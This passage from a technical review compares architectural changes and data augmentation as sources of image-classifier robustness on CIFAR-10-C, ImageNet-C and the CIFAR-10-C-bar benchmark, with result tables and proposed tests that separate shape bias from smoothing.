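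The contrastive loss produces a different pattern, but it raises accuracy more on clean images than on corrupted ones, so the gap between them grows from 16.5 points to 17.1. The classifier looks slightly more accurate overall but no more robust. Ranabhat and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, so some of these differences may be noise. They also leave measuring shape bias to future work, so we can't tell from the study whether either loss increased shape bias or whether shape bias caused the gains.

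### Stable features and network depth

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) avoid the distinction between shape and texture altogether. In *Suppress and Diversify*, they call a feature robust if corrupting the image changes it little relative to the change in the image:

$$
\frac{\lVert z-\hat z\rVert}{\lVert x-h(x)\rVert}<\gamma
$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $h(x)$ is the corrupted image, $z$ and $\hat z$ are the feature's values on $x$ and $h(x)$, and $\gamma$ is a chosen threshold. In a ResNet-18 trained on clean images, the share of robust features fell steadily from early to late layers under both Gaussian noise and fog.

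To see whether such features matter, they ranked the channels in the network's first stage by stability and switched off either the more stable half or the less stable half. They then trained a new final classifier on clean images. Under all 15 corruptions, networks that kept the stable half had a smaller drop from clean to corrupted accuracy. (A smaller drop can also come from lower clean accuracy, as it did with AKOrN.)

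This plausibly explains where robustness is lost, but it doesn't favour shape over other explanations of the gain. A channel that only blurs the image would count as robust, and so would one that always outputs the same number. The finding by Patel and colleagues that ODF-Net's deeper features stay more similar under corruption has the same limitation. If stability declines with depth, removing late layers, as ODF-Net does, may help whatever the added stream represents.

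Yang and colleagues built a training method on this idea, and it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.7%. But the method uses corrupted images to choose which channels to keep, so the gain isn't evidence about training on clean images alone.

### The best reply for shape

A defender of the shape account can argue that Mummadi and colleagues tested the wrong kind of shape. Edge maps teach a network to use thin, sharp lines, which noise and blur easily damage. A robust network would need to use coarse shape instead, the rough form and arrangement of parts that remain when fine detail is gone. Edge maps also had only a hundredth of the weight of photographs in the second stage of training, so the network may have learned one way to classify outlines and another to classify photographs.

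On this view, smoothing is how a network comes to use coarse shape, so the two explanations are compatible. Experiments with blurred training images give this some support. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* reports that networks trained on strongly blurred images classified cue-conflict pictures by shape more than 60% of the time. But the effect depends on how the network is trained. In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) trained on a mix of blurred and sharp images and found only a slight reduction in texture bias.

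This is a good answer to the edge-map result, but it undercuts much of the claim about architecture. If removing fine detail is enough to produce robust shape features, a plain low-pass filter should produce them too, and oriented filters and diffusion blocks are unnecessary.

The contrast results also count against the reply. Lowering the contrast leaves every outline in place, so a network that uses coarse shape should stay accurate, yet both low-pass controls lost accuracy on contrast. The defender could answer that the network must also adjust for edge strength, which ODF-Net's division does. That hypothesis is reasonable and more specific than "shape makes networks robust", but nobody has tested it by removing the division.

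### Tests that would tell them apart

The first step is to measure shape bias before and after a change to the network. If the bias doesn't rise, the shape explanation is doubtful. A rise could still come from smoothing, as the experiments with strong blur show, so the comparison needs a third network with a plain low-pass filter, the same training and about the same corruption accuracy. If the new design is still more shape-biased than this control, it has changed something that smoothing does not.

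Other tests can separate the two accounts more sharply:

| Test images | Prediction if the network relies more on shape | Prediction if it only smooths |
|---|---|---|
| Thin outline drawings | Better than the baseline | No better, probably worse |
| Shuffled patches | Worse than the baseline and the low-pass control | About the same as the low-pass control |
| Low contrast, without any division in the network | Better than the baseline | Worse than the baseline |

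Outline drawings are useful for testing this claim because their shape lies in fine detail, so smoothing removes it. Mummadi and colleagues tested networks on edge maps of their validation images. The network trained only on photographs scored 18.5%, and the one also trained on stylised photographs scored 48.6%, although neither had trained on edge maps. A low-pass filter would be unlikely to produce that improvement.

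Shuffling the pieces of an image damages its shape but keeps the texture within each piece. A network that relies on shape should therefore lose more accuracy than its baseline. A network that beat its baseline on shuffled images as well as on noise and blur would just be a better classifier. Rotating each piece in place is a useful second version of the test. Both versions create artificial boundaries between the pieces, which could affect some networks more than others, so reporting both would help.

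Elastic transformation is the only corruption in CIFAR-10-C aimed at shape, and the results on it don't settle whether shape explains the gain. ODF-Net gains just 1.9 points on it, as the shape account predicts, but Modas's low-pass training also gains less there than on average.

*The Shape of Events* (2026) uses several of these tests together. It compares nine ResNet-34 models on cue-conflict images, on images stripped of colour and texture, and on shuffled and rotated patches. The models include some trained on noise, on adversarial examples and on stylised images.

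Doing the same on CIFAR-10 would require some new images. Seven of its ten classes are among the 16 categories that Geirhos and colleagues used. They made five images for each pairing of shape and texture, so 210 of their cue-conflict images take both cues from those seven classes. But shrinking these images to 32 pixels would act as a strong low-pass filter and remove much of the texture. A fair test needs cue-conflict images made at that size, with textures coarse enough for a person to see.

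## Comparison with augmentation-based training

Mummadi and colleagues found that varied training images did more for robustness than shape bias. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix, which varies the training images, raises corruption accuracy by almost sixteen points over its baseline, whereas the structural designs described so far raise it by at most about seven over theirs. These gains come from different experiments, so comparing them takes some care. A structural change might also still help a network that already has good augmentation.

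### How AugMix works

AugMix uses nine simple operations, such as rotating an image, shifting it sideways or reducing its number of brightness levels. For each training image, after the usual random flip and crop, the procedure that Hendrycks and colleagues designed has four steps:

1. Pick one to three operations at random and apply them one after another, each at a random strength. The result is a "chain".
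2. Make three such chains, all starting from the same image.
3. Draw three random weights that add up to 1, and use them to average the three results pixel by pixel.
4. Blend this average with the original image in a random proportion.

In symbols, with $c_i$ for the chains, $w_i$ for their weights and $m$ for the original's share,

$$
x_{\text{mix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\big(w_1c_1(x)+w_2c_2(x)+w_3c_3(x)\big)
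$$

If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and $m$ is 0.4, the final image is 40% the original, 30% the first chain, 18% the second and 12% the third. Applying many operations in a row can distort an image beyond recognition. Mixing avoids this and still produces a wide variety of images.

The software makes two mixed versions of every image and compares the network's predictions for them with its prediction for the original. Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the three sets of class probabilities and $M$ their average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much they disagree:

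$$
\operatorname{JS}=\tfrac13\sum_{i=1}^{3}\operatorname{KL}(p_i\,\|\,M),\qquad
\operatorname{KL}(p\,\|\,M)=\sum_k p[k]\,\ln\frac{p[k]}{M[k]}
$$

The training objective is the usual classification loss on the original image plus $\lambda$ times this divergence, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

For example, a network that only has to tell cats from dogs might give "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.7 and 0.5 on the mixed versions. The average prediction is 0.7, the three KL terms are 0.116, 0 and 0.087, and their mean, the divergence, is about 0.07. The divergence would be zero if the three predictions were identical, and 0.64 if the network were certain of "cat" for two versions and certain of "dog" for the third.

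### What each part of AugMix contributes

On a WideResNet-40-2, AugMix lowers average error on the usual 15 corruptions from 26.9% to 11.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested its parts separately:

| Training images | Error without the penalty | Error with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 26.9% | – |
| One random chain per image | 17.0% | 14.7% |
| Mixed chains | 13.1% | 11.2% |

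Random augmentation chains alone account for 9.9 of the 15.7 points of error reduction. Mixing removes another 3.5 to 3.9 points and the penalty about two, and each helps almost as much when the other is already in use. A learned AutoAugment policy, without the operations that overlap with the benchmark, lowered the error only to 23.9%. Random chains were therefore much more useful here than a policy tuned for clean accuracy.

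AugMix reduced corruption error on several backbones: from 30.8% to 15.0% on a plain convolutional network, from 30.7% to 12.7% on a DenseNet and from 27.5% to 10.9% on a ResNeXt. Better clean accuracy doesn't explain the gain. On the WideResNet, AugMix lowered clean error only from 5.2% to 4.9%. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, lowered clean error further, to 4.6%, but left corruption error at 27.1%.

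AugMix improved accuracy on every corruption at every severity. Its Fourier heat map shows that the network became much more robust to middle and high frequencies and stayed robust to low ones, without the trade-off that Gaussian noise training produces.

### Blur in a method without blur

Although AugMix has no blur operation, some of its mixtures are blurred. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on mixtures made from one type of operation at a time and tested them on motion blur. Geometric operations such as shifts helped a lot, while colour operations gave no gain. Mintun et al. point out that overlaying shifted copies of an image can look like blur.

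The arithmetic supports this. If we mix an image equally with a copy of itself shifted sideways by $d$ pixels, and ignore the borders, a wave with $u$ cycles across the image keeps this fraction of its strength:

$$
\left|\cos\frac{\pi u d}{32}\right|
$$

A one-pixel shift leaves stripes eight pixels apart at 92% of their strength and stripes four pixels apart at 71%, but erases the finest stripes. ODF-Net's diffusion step has similar figures for the first two, 93% and 76%. A two-pixel shift erases stripes four pixels apart but keeps the finest ones at full strength.

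Part of AugMix's gain may come from the same kind of smoothing that a low-pass filter provides. But an AugMix network is also trained on sharp images and can still use their fine detail. A fixed filter at the input removes that detail from every image, which may be why it lowers clean accuracy and AugMix doesn't.

### AutoAugment, and training on all corruptions but one

Yin and colleagues show most clearly how augmentation affects robustness to individual corruptions. The table compares WideResNet-28-10 networks trained with AutoAugment, minus its brightness and contrast operations, to ones trained on all the test corruptions except the one being tested. The second column combines results from many networks, one for each omitted corruption and severity. The corruptions are listed from lowest to highest frequency.

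| Corruption | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Change with AutoAugment | Change with all-but-one training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 90.0 | +4.7 | +0.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | +13.0 | +7.9 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | +1.4 | −0.9 |
| Snow | 85.1 | +4.3 | – |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | +4.1 | – |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 | +9.5 | +13.7 |
| Elastic | 86.0 | +1.3 | +6.2 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | −2.5 | +20.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | +15.7 | +21.8 |
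| Defocus blur | 84.6 | +7.7 | +10.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | +19.4 | +28.3 |
| JPEG | 80.1 | +1.3 | +8.0 |
| Speckle noise | 70.4 | +10.8 | +23.1 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | +10.6 | +25.7 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | +31.3 | +35.9 |
| Average of the 13 with both results | 76.4 | +9.6 | +15.5 |
| Clean images | 96.3 | +0.7 | −0.8 |

AutoAugment improves fog, contrast and most blurs together, which the low-pass filter can't do. It gets worse only on pixelation.

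Training on every corruption except the one being tested helps more on average than AutoAugment, but AutoAugment does better by 2 to 5 points on fog, contrast and brightness, even though it includes none of the benchmark's corruptions by name. This is probably because some of its operations stretch or flatten the range of brightness in an image. When fog was held out, the remaining corruptions included no close substitute for it.

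AutoAugment's benefit varies considerably between papers. It gained 8.9 points on the corruptions used by Yin and colleagues but only 3.0 in the experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, who used a smaller network and the usual 15 corruptions. They also removed AutoAugment's colour, sharpness and Cutout operations (Cutout blanks out a square of the image). An AutoAugment score is therefore hard to interpret without the list of operations.

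### The best results so far

In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) reported 93.54% accuracy on the usual 15 corruptions, which they describe as state of the art. The previous leader they cite from the public leaderboard RobustBench is NoisyMix, at 92.78%. NoisyMix combines AugMix and its consistency penalty with noise and mixing inside the network.

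Their method draws on a million artificial CIFAR-10 images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Software then repaints some of the real and artificial images in the style of randomly chosen paintings. A pretrained network turns both pictures into feature maps, and each feature channel $c$ of the photograph takes on the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the same channel $s$ in the painting:

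$$
c'=\sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}+\mu(s)
$$

A second network turns the result back into an image. Repainting makes the artificial images much worse by a standard measure of realism, but more useful for training.

All the networks in the table are WideResNet-28-4s. Siedel and colleagues give the best of three runs for their main comparisons.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) |
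|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 94.61 | 71.55 |
| Artificial images added | 95.81 | 72.76 |
| Random erasing | 95.87 | 72.86 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 96.57 | 74.61 |
| Random erasing and noise | 95.79 | 85.01 |
| AugMix | 95.82 | 86.57 |
| TrivialAugment | 96.83 | 87.10 |
| TrivialAugment, random erasing and noise | 96.83 | 91.71 |
| NoisyMix, 300 epochs | 96.65 | 92.35 |
| Stylised artificial images, TrivialAugment, random erasing and noise | 96.45 | 92.41 |
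| NoisyMix, 600 epochs | 96.86 | 92.80 |
| Stylised artificial images and the same additions, 600 epochs | 97.01 | 93.54 |

(Mixup averages pairs of images and their labels. TrivialAugment applies randomly selected operations from the same set as AutoAugment.)

The 93.54% reflects more than the effect of stylised images, since TrivialAugment, random erasing and noise reach 91.71% without stylised or artificial images. Adding noise in random patches to random erasing raises accuracy by 12 points. Siedel and colleagues left out the noise types that appear in the test, but other kinds of noise are still a close substitute. TrivialAugment may also overlap with the benchmark, because AutoAugment's original set includes brightness and contrast. Siedel and colleagues also tuned their settings partly for robustness on validation images, so the test corruptions probably influenced the choice of method.

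AugMix has an error of 13.4% here, slightly worse than the 11.2% it reached on the smaller WideResNet-40-2. Perhaps this version lacks the consistency penalty, since Hendrycks and colleagues report a similar error, 13.1%, without it.

*AR2* (Zhang, Wang and Zhao, 2025) reports a corruption error of 30.4 on CIFAR-10-C with a ResNet-34, against 42.5 for AugMix. These are normalised scores, not percentages of images misclassified. The paper trains a separate network for each of the 15 test corruptions, using that corruption at severity 3, and tests each network on the corruption it was trained on. This would be useful to someone who knows which corruption to expect, but it doesn't test robustness to unseen corruptions.

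Training a specialised network on one corruption rarely made it worse on the others. Among the 210 pairings of a specialised network with a corruption it was not trained on, the network did worse than the original in only seven, six of which involved the network trained on low contrast.

The other method, published by Yang and colleagues in 2026, chooses stable filters in the first layer. Their results are on ImageNet and other full-sized photographs, not CIFAR-10-C, but they are relevant to whether the gains from structure and augmentation add together.

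### Structure and augmentation on equal terms

A fair comparison would use one backbone, one list of corruptions and one training schedule, with similar clean accuracy. No structural paper discussed here meets all of these conditions on CIFAR-10-C. The closest available comparison uses results from two papers. Hossain and colleagues tested their LP-ReLU activation function on a WideResNet-40-2, the network also used in the AugMix ablation, and both have scores for the usual 15 corruptions.

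| Method | Backbone | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP-ReLU alone | WideResNet-40-2 | 96.0 → 96.2 | 71.9 → 77.7 | 21% |
| AugMix | WideResNet-40-2 | 94.8 → 95.1 | 73.1 → 88.8 | 58% |
| ODF-Net-18 | ResNet-18 | 86.3 → 86.4 | 70.2 → 76.0 | 19% |
| TrivialAugment, random erasing and noise | WideResNet-28-4 | 94.6 → 96.8 | 71.6 → 91.7 | 71% |

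AugMix gains nearly three times as much accuracy as LP-ReLU on the same backbone, from a similar starting point. It also improves on all 15 corruptions, while LP-ReLU loses accuracy on four. The training schedules differ, but that is unlikely to explain a ten-point difference in gain.

ODF-Net has no such match, because Patel and colleagues trained no network with augmentation. The closest figure is from Miyato and colleagues, whose ResNet-18 used AugMix, colour jitter and pretraining. It scored 81.5% at the highest severity, which is more than ODF-Net-18's average over all five severities. But it also trained for ten times as many epochs on CIFAR-10, so the difference can't be attributed to augmentation alone.

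Patel and colleagues correctly object that augmentation adds computation to training. With AugMix's consistency penalty, for example, a network processes three versions of each image. Siedel and colleagues timed an epoch on CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size as CIFAR-10's, at 18 seconds for ordinary training, 38 for NoisyMix and 48 for stylisation with TrivialAugment. At 48 seconds per epoch, 600 epochs would take about eight hours on one graphics card. Augmentation adds no computation after training, however, while ODF-Net-18 remains slower than its baseline on single images.

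ODF-Net's other advantage is its small size, at 4.2 million parameters. But a WideResNet-40-2 has only about 2.2 million and reaches 88.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C when trained with AugMix, so a small network evidently doesn't need a special architecture to be robust.

*A Winning Hand* (2021) argues that compressing a deep network can also improve its robustness. Yang and colleagues class its approach among those that combine augmentations through ensembles, or groups of networks. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (2025) scores networks on accuracy, corruption error and compression ratio together. The same three measures would suit a comparison between ODF-Net and a compressed ResNet-18 trained with augmentation.

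On ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and colleagues compared AugMix with a structural change, Zhang's blur before downsampling. Normalised mCE was 80.6 for their standard ResNet-50, 73.4 with the blur and 68.4 with AugMix. The blur did better than AugMix on fog and brightness, tied on frost and did worse on the other twelve corruptions.

This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the blur. It uses a baseline trained for the study but networks that Zhang had already trained for the blur, and ResNet-50s from other sources score about 76.7 with no structural change. More than half of the 7.2-point gain may therefore come from the difference in training. The AugMix network was trained for 180 epochs, so the three networks differ in more than the method under test.

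*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) recommends testing every method under the same set of augmentations, which makes it harder to overstate a gain that appears with only one way of training. For a claim about architecture, the most obvious example is a gain over a weak baseline trained without augmentation.

### Do the gains add up?

Suppose a structural change raises accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by six points with ordinary training. If it corrects the same mistakes as AugMix, most of that gain should disappear when the baseline and the new design are both trained with AugMix, but much of it should remain if the change corrects different mistakes. Testing this requires training each design both with and without AugMix.

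Yang and colleagues come closest to this, using many kinds of training on ImageNet. In the first few epochs, their method identifies first-layer filters whose responses change little under synthetic contrast changes and added noise. It keeps the most stable half and replaces the rest with copies of them, after shuffling the copies' channels and flipping or transposing them. The filters then stay fixed, which gives the finished network a front end somewhat like ODF-Net's. The table shows normalised mCE for ResNet-50, where lower is better.

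| Training | Without filter selection | With filter selection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 72.4 | −4.3 |
| AugMix | 72.8 | 68.1 | −4.7 |
| AutoAugment | 73.2 | 68.6 | −4.6 |
| Mixup | 71.7 | 68.1 | −3.6 |
| TrivialAugment | 70.3 | 67.7 | −2.6 |
| Modern recipe with several augmentations | 66.5 | 61.5 | −5.0 |

AugMix alone lowers mCE by 3.9 and filter selection alone by 4.3. Together they lower it by 8.6, slightly more than the sum. The gain from filter selection shrinks with TrivialAugment but not with the modern recipe, which includes TrivialAugment, so there is no clear sign that stronger augmentation makes the filters redundant.

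The small differences between rows may be chance, since accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2% to 37.6% across eight runs of the method on a ResNet-18. Filter selection lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points in every row. The experiment shows that a robust front end can add to the robustness gained from AugMix, but it does not show that a front end chosen without altered images would do so.

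Results on CIFAR-10-C also support this, though less clearly. LP-ReLU gained 6.8 points without the frequency augmentation that Hossain and colleagues paired with it, and roughly 10 to 12 points with it, depending on which of their two conflicting scores for the augmented baseline is used. They designed LP-ReLU and the augmentation together, so the pairing may be unusually favourable. On ImageNet photographs, the smoothing penalty that Saikia and colleagues added to AugMix also lowered average error, but with the usual losses on fog and clean images.

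Yin and colleagues' results suggest where combining a low-pass filter with AutoAugment might help. The filter beats AutoAugment by 21 points on pixelation and 11 on glass blur, while AutoAugment is far ahead on contrast, fog and impulse noise. A network with the better of the two scores on every corruption would average 88.7%, compared with 86.1% for AutoAugment alone. But a network that combined the two methods might also have the filter's losses on contrast and fog.

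CIFAR-10-C now leaves little room for a structural gain of the usual size. The best network of Siedel and colleagues is only 3.5 points less accurate on corrupted images than on clean ones, so a 5.8-point gain would also require better clean accuracy. If a new architecture removed 19% of that network's errors, as ODF-Net-18 did for its baseline, accuracy would rise by about 1.3 points. The gains from different augmentations already overlap. On CIFAR-100-C, TrivialAugment alone adds 17.0 points and stylisation alone adds 13.4, but together they add 21.3.

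The four-network experiment would also help distinguish between the explanations for ODF-Net's gain. If the gain comes mostly from smoothing, AugMix should remove much of it on blur and pixelation, because AugMix already trains the network on partly blurred images. A gain on contrast from the division step might shrink less.

### The case for structure, and the reply

Supporters of structural methods can argue that augmentation helps only with corruptions it resembles, and nobody knows in advance which corruptions a network will meet. A good architecture, on this view, should help with any of them. If they are right, a high score with augmentation may mostly measure how closely the training images resemble the test images.

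Mintun and colleagues found good evidence for this worry. They describe a transformation $t$ by the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network, $f(t)$. The distance from a set of augmentations to a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average to the *nearest* sampled augmentation:

$$
d=\min_{a\in A}\,\big\lVert f(a)-\operatorname{mean}_{c}\,f(c)\big\rVert
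$$

They calculated this distance for all 512 combinations of AugMix's nine operations and trained a WideResNet-40-2 with each. The rank correlation between distance and error exceeded 0.6 on 12 of the 15 corruptions, so closer augmentations generally meant fewer errors. Solarising, which inverts the brighter pixels of an image, was close to impulse noise because both insert bright pixels. AutoAugment includes solarising, which may be why it gained 31 points on impulse noise but only 11 on shot noise.

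Using the nearest augmentation makes sense because a network needs to see only a few images similar to the corrupted test images. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. Removing the test corruptions from an augmentation by name therefore doesn't make the training and test data independent. Mintun and colleagues also found that methods designed for robustness helped much less on corruptions unlike those in the benchmark.

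Architectures also reflect assumptions about which corruptions will occur. A low-pass filter is suited to corruption in fine detail, so it does badly on fog. ODF-Net's edge filters and division by the mean suit corruptions that leave edges in place. Designers can also fit such assumptions to the benchmark by comparing architectures on it, so clean training alone doesn't show that an architecture will handle new corruptions.

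Structural changes and augmentation can be combined. Yin and colleagues doubt that augmentation alone will solve the robustness problem, and they call for better architectures to use with it. On that view, the most useful structural result would be a gain over a strongly augmented baseline, even of only a point or two.

A third approach is to recompute a network's normalisation statistics at test time, which requires no change to the training images or architecture. Many networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean from each channel and divides by a standard deviation. The network normally records both values during training, but one can recompute them from a batch of unlabelled, corrupted test images. This can offset a loss of contrast, much as ODF-Net's division by the mean does. Mintun and colleagues cite work by Schneider and colleagues in which this reduced corruption error.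 It may correct some of the same mistakes as a robust front end, since at the highest severity of ImageNet-C, the filter selection of Yang and colleagues raised the score of a network with recomputed statistics only from 31.5% to 31.9%. The method also needs a batch of test images with similar corruption, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of a network that classifies each image on its own.

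## Corruptions outside the benchmark and changes in real photographs

If augmentation protects a network mainly against corruptions that resemble its training images, a structure that works on clean images may have the advantage on unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues built a set of such corruptions for CIFAR-10 and used it to test augmentations, but it can test architectures just as well.

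### How far similarity predicts error

Mintun and colleagues' measure of similarity, the minimal sample distance, is the distance from a corruption to the nearest sampled augmentation. They estimated it by averaging over 100 images and 100 random versions of each corruption, and searching 100,000 augmentations for the nearest one.

The rank correlation between this distance and error is highest for impulse noise (0.90). It falls below 0.6 only for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suggest that the correlation is weak for brightness because brightness varies so much between photographs. The weak correlation for pixelation matters more here, since structural methods often gain a lot on that corruption.

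In another experiment, they trained networks on small fixed subsets of AugMix's transformations. About 1,000 random transformations worked as well as the full range. The 100 or so closest to the test corruptions worked slightly better, while the most distant ones lowered accuracy by about five points.

This supports one argument for structural methods. A new design and its baseline train on the same flips and crops, so neither one's training images are closer to the test corruptions, and similarity can't explain a difference in their robustness. A design that smooths its own input is an exception, because it in effect trains on blurred images, which are similar to the blurs in CIFAR-10-C.

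Mintun and colleagues also ran a version in which they did no training on augmented images and only updated a trained network's stored normalisation statistics to match those images. The distance still predicted error, though less well. Some of the benefit of augmentation may therefore come from aligning feature statistics, which a normalising layer might do without altered images.

### Ten dissimilar corruptions

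To build the new test, CIFAR-10-C̄ (read "C-bar"), Mintun and colleagues adapted 30 image filters and noise patterns from public sources, each at ten severities. They then sampled 100,000 candidate benchmarks, each with ten corruptions at five severities. Every candidate had to be about as hard as CIFAR-10-C for an ordinary network, to within one point of average error. This prevents the search from simply picking the most destructive filters. They scored each candidate by its distance from the old benchmark:

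$$
D=\operatorname{mean}_{c\,\in\,\text{new}}\;\min_{c'\in\,\text{old}}\;\lVert \bar f(c)-\bar f(c')\rVert
$$

Here $\bar f(c)$ is the average effect of corruption $c$, at one severity, on a network's features. Because of the minimum, a new corruption scores well only if it is far from *every* old one. The ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance became CIFAR-10-C̄. Mintun and colleagues fixed this procedure before looking at any augmentation's results, so they didn't choose corruptions to make a particular method look bad.

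The table shows their results for a WideResNet-40-2, averaged over ten runs. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images. The last three columns give the change in accuracy.

| Corruption | Ordinary error (%) | AutoAugment | AugMix | Patch Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue noise sample | 42.9 | +25.2 | +33.1 | +33.9 |
| Chromatic aberration | 42.9 | +11.1 | +23.7 | −16.6 |
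| Inverse sparkles | 43.3 | +2.9 | +13.0 | +7.9 |
| Checkerboard | 23.3 | +5.7 | +9.9 | +1.7 |
| Ripple | 21.6 | −1.9 | +9.5 | +0.1 |
| Lines | 26.2 | +2.6 | +8.2 | +5.6 |
| Circular motion blur | 11.8 | +2.3 | +5.9 | −1.0 |
| Sparkles | 21.0 | +3.5 | +5.5 | +1.7 |
| Pinch and twirl | 11.3 | +0.6 | +3.0 | +2.5 |
| Brown noise | 27.2 | +9.7 | −0.6 | −2.9 |
| Average, CIFAR-10-C̄ | 27.1 | +6.1 | +11.1 | +3.3 |
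| Average, CIFAR-10-C | 27.0 | +7.6 | +15.9 | +10.0 |

Error is only 0.1 percentage points higher on the new corruptions than on the old ones for the ordinary network, but 1.6 points higher for AutoAugment, 4.9 for AugMix and 6.8 for Patch Gaussian. (One of the paper's tables lists 5.9 for AugMix, but the appendix lists 4.9, which matches the rise in error from 11.1% to 16.0%.) AugMix still has the lowest error on both sets and retains about 70% of its gain over the ordinary network, while Patch Gaussian retains a third.

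Even that third is doubtful, because Patch Gaussian does no better than ordinary training on the nine corruptions other than blue noise sample. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that blue noise sample resembles impulse noise and that a flaw in their measure may have led to its inclusion, perhaps because the corruption scatters dark pixels instead of bright ones.

Brown noise is the most useful of the ten for distinguishing structural gains from the effects of smoothing. By the usual definition, its energy falls with the square of the frequency, roughly as a photograph's does. The low-pass filter that removes 78% of the energy of independent pixel noise would therefore remove only about 23% of the energy of brown noise, and about the same share of the picture's variation. The ratio of picture to noise would hardly change, so a design that only smooths should gain almost nothing on brown noise,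 however well it does on the noises in CIFAR-10-C. Improvement is possible, since AutoAugment gains almost ten points on brown noise.

More recently, Siedel and colleagues showed how much the choice of corruptions affects the ranking of methods. They trained a WideResNet-28-4 in many ways and tested it on both sets. The gains below are relative to training with flips and crops.

| Training | Gain on the usual 15 | Gain on CIFAR-10-C̄ |
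|---|---|---|
| Random erasing | +1.3 | +7.9 |
| Mixup and CutMix | +3.1 | +9.8 |
| Random erasing and noise | +13.5 | +10.9 |
| AugMix | +15.0 | +12.0 |
| TrivialAugment | +15.6 | +13.8 |
| TrivialAugment, random erasing and noise | +20.2 | +15.6 |

Adding noise to random erasing improves results by 12 points on CIFAR-10-C but only three on the new corruptions in CIFAR-10-C̄. Random erasing alone seems to help very little on CIFAR-10-C but quite a lot on CIFAR-10-C̄, probably because checkerboards and lines also hide parts of the picture. A structural gain of six points on CIFAR-10-C could therefore be smaller or larger on CIFAR-10-C̄.

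### Models that don't depend mainly on augmentation

Mintun and colleagues built a similar set for ImageNet, called ImageNet-C̄, and used it to check whether the new corruptions were simply harder for any robust model. They tested five published models whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation. The first four rows of the table show networks from their main experiment for comparison.

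| Model | Error, ImageNet-C (%) | Error, ImageNet-C̄ (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 58.1 | 57.7 | −0.4 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | +3.2 |
| ResNet-50, Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | +7.3 |
| ResNet-50, stylised images | 52.4 | 55.8 | +3.4 |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram images | 38.1 | 39.2 | +1.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7 | 53.4 | −2.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0, Noisy Student | 52.1 | 52.2 | +0.1 |
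| Vision transformer (ViT-S) | 44.5 | 41.1 | −3.4 |
| ResNeSt-50 | 44.4 | 41.6 | −2.8 |

The five models show no consistent loss, which is the best indirect evidence that a structural gain might persist when the corruptions change. ResNeSt-50, a ResNet with a form of attention added, is the closest of the five to a structural change, and its lead over the ordinary ResNet-50 grows from 13.7 points to 16.1.

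The five models' results are still weak evidence about CIFAR-10-C, because the models classify full-sized photographs. One of them was trained on an enormous collection of Instagram images. Noisy Student, in which a network learns from another network's labels, also uses augmentation. None of the five has added smoothing, fixed edge filters or oscillators. Mintun and colleagues downloaded the five models from different sources, so ResNeSt's lead over a ResNet-50 they trained themselves could partly come from differences in training.

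A structural claim depends on whether the gain over a matched baseline survives, so the comparison in the last column also isn't quite the right one. The only pair with the same architecture is the two EfficientNets. Noisy Student lowers error by 3.6 points on ImageNet-C but by 1.2 on ImageNet-C̄, so two-thirds of its gain disappears even though its own error hardly changes.

The gain from training on stylised images shrinks from 5.7 points on ImageNet-C to 1.9 on the new set, even though style transfer doesn't look like any of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it helps mostly with high-frequency corruptions, which are rarer in the new set. A structural gain that comes from smoothing could shrink for the same reason, even without altered training images.

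### Fitting a design to the benchmark

A designer who trains only on clean images can still choose among variants by their CIFAR-10-C scores, which can raise the published score in two ways.

Luck is one reason the best of several variants can score higher than the rest. If ten variants are equally good and their measured scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of half a point, the best would beat the average by about 0.8 points. That is far too little to explain ODF-Net's gain of 5.8 points, but it is more than the gain of some methods.

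The other is more serious, because extra training runs don't remove it. CIFAR-10-C contains a particular mix of corruptions, and selection favours designs that suit the mix. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, the low-pass filter gained 11.5 points on noise, blur and pixelation and lost 3.0 on everything else. If those corruptions make up a share $p$ of the test, its average gain is

$$
11.5\,p-3.0\,(1-p)=14.5\,p-3.0
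$$

Their share was 60%, which gives 5.7 points. The filter would beat an unfiltered network on any test where that share exceeds about 21%. A designer who uses such a test to choose between designs will tend to end up with smoothing, intentionally or not.

Mintun and colleagues compare the problem to ordinary machine learning, with the augmentations as a training set and the corruptions as a test set. Both sets are tiny by that standard, with about ten augmentation operations and 15 corruptions. They argue for separate validation and test sets *of corruptions*. The same argument applies to a structural method, with the designer's choices in place of the augmentations.

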